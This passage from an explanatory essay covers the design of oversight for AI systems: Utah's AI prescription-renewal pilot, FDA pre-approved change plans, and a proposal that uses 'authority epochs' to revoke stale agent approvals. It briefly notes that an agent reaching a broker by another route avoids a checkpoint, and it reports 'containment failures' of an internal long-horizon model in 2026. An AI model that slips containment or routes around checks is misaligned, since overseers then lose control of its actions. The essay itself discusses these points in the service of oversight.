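If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes. A significant change outside the plan still needs a fresh review.

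A plan for a renewal system might permit an update that reads new pharmacy labels once the update has correctly identified the drug and dose in 995 of 1,000 test photographs. It might permit less cautious settings if independent doctors approve at least as large a share of the recommended renewals as before, and if the extra renewals include no serious error. Adding injectable drugs would need a separate decision, because they carry different risks and doctors ask different questions about them. Doctronic left injectables off its first list for safety and hopes to add some later.

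The main advantage over case-by-case approval is that the regulator sets the pass mark before anybody has a result to defend. The manufacturer can also correct a known weakness without waiting months for permission. But the regulator gives up the chance to judge the finished change using what it has learned since setting the test, and a test written in 2026 may be a poor one for a model retrained in 2028 on different patients.

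The FDA also expects such changes to keep a device within its intended use, so a plan is better suited to improving how a system does a permitted job than to giving it a new job. The online shop could pre-approve updates to the script that sets customer limits, each with its own test, and still require a named manager to decide when the operations agent first touches payment settings.

### Authority that can shrink

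So far, these arrangements mainly concern expansion, but Utah has also narrowed Doctronic's authority. In response to safety concerns, it removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The state's slides show one removal, while HealthDay later reported two. The rest of the programme continued, which is more proportionate than suspending everything over a doubt about one drug.

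The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its legal protection from enforcement, but someone at the company would still have to switch off the software and deal with renewals already on their way to pharmacies. If the state removes a drug on Tuesday, a patient may still collect it on Wednesday under an approval from Monday.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a technical method for adjusting a software agent's authority. The *ceiling* is the most authority that the agent's *principal* (the person or organisation it acts for) is willing to permit. The agent's *effective authority* is what current evidence and policy justify, and it can never exceed the ceiling. It can rise towards the ceiling as the evidence improves and fall as the evidence worsens.

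A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the present state of the agent and its surroundings. Evidence is valid if it is still sound as evidence, and applicable if it concerns present conditions. Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care visits illustrates the difference. Even if every figure in it is correct, it concerns diagnosis, so it should count for little in a decision about renewals.

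Evidence about an agent can stop applying even if the agent hasn't changed. The proposal's example is a trading agent tested in markets with ordinary volatility. During a severe disruption, the test results are still accurate, but the conditions they assumed no longer hold. The agent's authority might then shrink from trading alone to making smaller trades, trading only with a person's approval, or only making recommendations. Its authority can grow again when conditions recover or someone produces evidence for the new ones.

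Some changes expand an agent's authority in one way and reduce it in another. Suppose the operations agent may change 10 servers alone, and the company then lets it change 50, but only with an engineer's approval each time. The proposal treats these two states as incomparable, which is more accurate than ranking every agent on one scale of trust. With a single scale, a company could call the change a precaution and overlook the 40 extra servers.

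The proposal handles approvals already in progress with a version number, the *authority epoch*. The number rises by one whenever effective authority increases or decreases, and every approval carries the number that was current when the system issued it. In the paper's example, an agent receives approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order joins a queue. Before a worker program sends it to the broker, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A worker that treated every queued order as approved would still place it. Under the proposal, a checkpoint just before the broker compares the two numbers and rejects the order. To place the trade, the agent then needs a complete new approval under epoch 42.

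In this example, the same policy justified less authority once the evidence changed, even though nobody had edited the policy or withdrawn the agent's credentials. A system that cancelled approvals only when somebody edited a rule would have missed the change.

The online shop could use the same method overnight. Suppose the operations agent queues 30 configuration changes under epoch 7 and has completed 18 when an update makes the monitoring software report memory in different units. The evidence for the agent's work no longer applies, so the epoch becomes 8 and the checkpoint rejects the remaining 12 changes. The 18 completed changes stay in place, and an engineer has to decide whether to reverse them.

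If the checkpoint sits at the start of the queue, an order can become outdated after passing it. Even if the checkpoint sits at the end, the limit might change between the check and the trade, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether the broker's system can check the limit and execute the trade in a single step. An agent that can reach the broker by another route avoids the check.

A more basic difficulty is that people have to declare what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody recorded that the shop's tests assumed memory readings were percentages, the new units would not trigger anything and the epoch would stay at 7. The method can reliably propagate a doubt once it is in the system, but it can't discover every assumption that engineers left out. According to the proposal, a written requirement also doesn't protect anybody if software can't observe or enforce it, and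 many social and ethical requirements have this problem.

The tests so far used a trading profile and a simulated broker. They checked whether one implementation refused anything not explicitly allowed, reduced and restored authority, and rejected stale orders. The implementation followed its rules in the scenarios its developer wrote, but the tests do not show that the method prevents harm, or that it works in medicine or on a company's servers.

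Withdrawal matters just as much inside an AI company, because a model can take actions with real effects for employees long before the public has access. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew internal access to a long-horizon model, one that works on long tasks with little help, and later restored limited access. After that summer's containment failures, it also let research resume one kind of work at a time. Restoring only some permissions at first is safer than restoring them all at once, because the incident has cast doubt on the evidence that justified them.

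### Who should decide

In Utah, Doctronic's doctors produced the evidence, a state office judged it, and the board with the medical expertise could only advise. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme. The state has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board, as well as an advisory group that includes several clinicians. Mello, one of the pilot's critics, is listed as a member of the advisory group.

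All of these parties have some stake in the outcome. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch and gains from more renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) tied the state's reputation for innovation to the pilot on the day the pilot launched, though the state told the board that it had no interest in any company's finances, and there is no reason to doubt this. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine, says that opposition to medical AI stems mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping work that only they may do, but their warnings about blood thinners may still be right.

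Dividing the decision to give an AI system more authority among several people is more realistic than looking for one person with no stake in the outcome. Utah moved in this direction with three healthcare pilots announced in October 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). In two of them, August AI will refill existing prescriptions and Expect Fitness will draw up plans for pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators.

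The third company, Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams and gels. It met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Doctors check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then check at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. Utah lets Nolla's software start a treatment, which Doctronic's cannot do, but only with eight drugs, all applied to the skin. One hundred patients give about 12 cases per drug on average, compared with 1.3 for Doctronic's first 250, so the evidence should fit Nolla's narrower task better.

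Outside reviewers need some power as well as independence. They can miss a fault if they see only the cases the company selects, and they cannot stop the next phase if all they can do is publish a report. Utah could let reviewers draw their own sample of renewals, including ones Doctronic's doctors approved without hesitation, and require itself to answer any objection in writing before phase two.

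Expanding and withdrawing authority also call for different procedures. A company can require several people to agree before a system gets more authority, and let any one of them reduce it. At the online shop, an engineer, a manager and someone from customer service might all have to approve the first change to payment settings, while the engineer on duty could stop such changes alone. Some of those stops will be false alarms. In medicine, false alarms can also do harm, because a patient who relied on the software may run out of tablets. Any plan for withdrawing authority should therefore include doctors who can take over the renewals.

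Whatever procedure Utah chooses, it will soon have to apply it many times. It has asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 further proposals, and is considering several long-term models, including a licence for AI systems with a supervised "digital residency". If each approval depends on data from the applicant's own staff, the office could fall behind or start taking applicants at their word. Independent evaluation may also help the companies. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio and colleagues, reports doubts about agents. A hospital put off by such doubts has more reason to trust an approval if the evaluator was free to refuse it.
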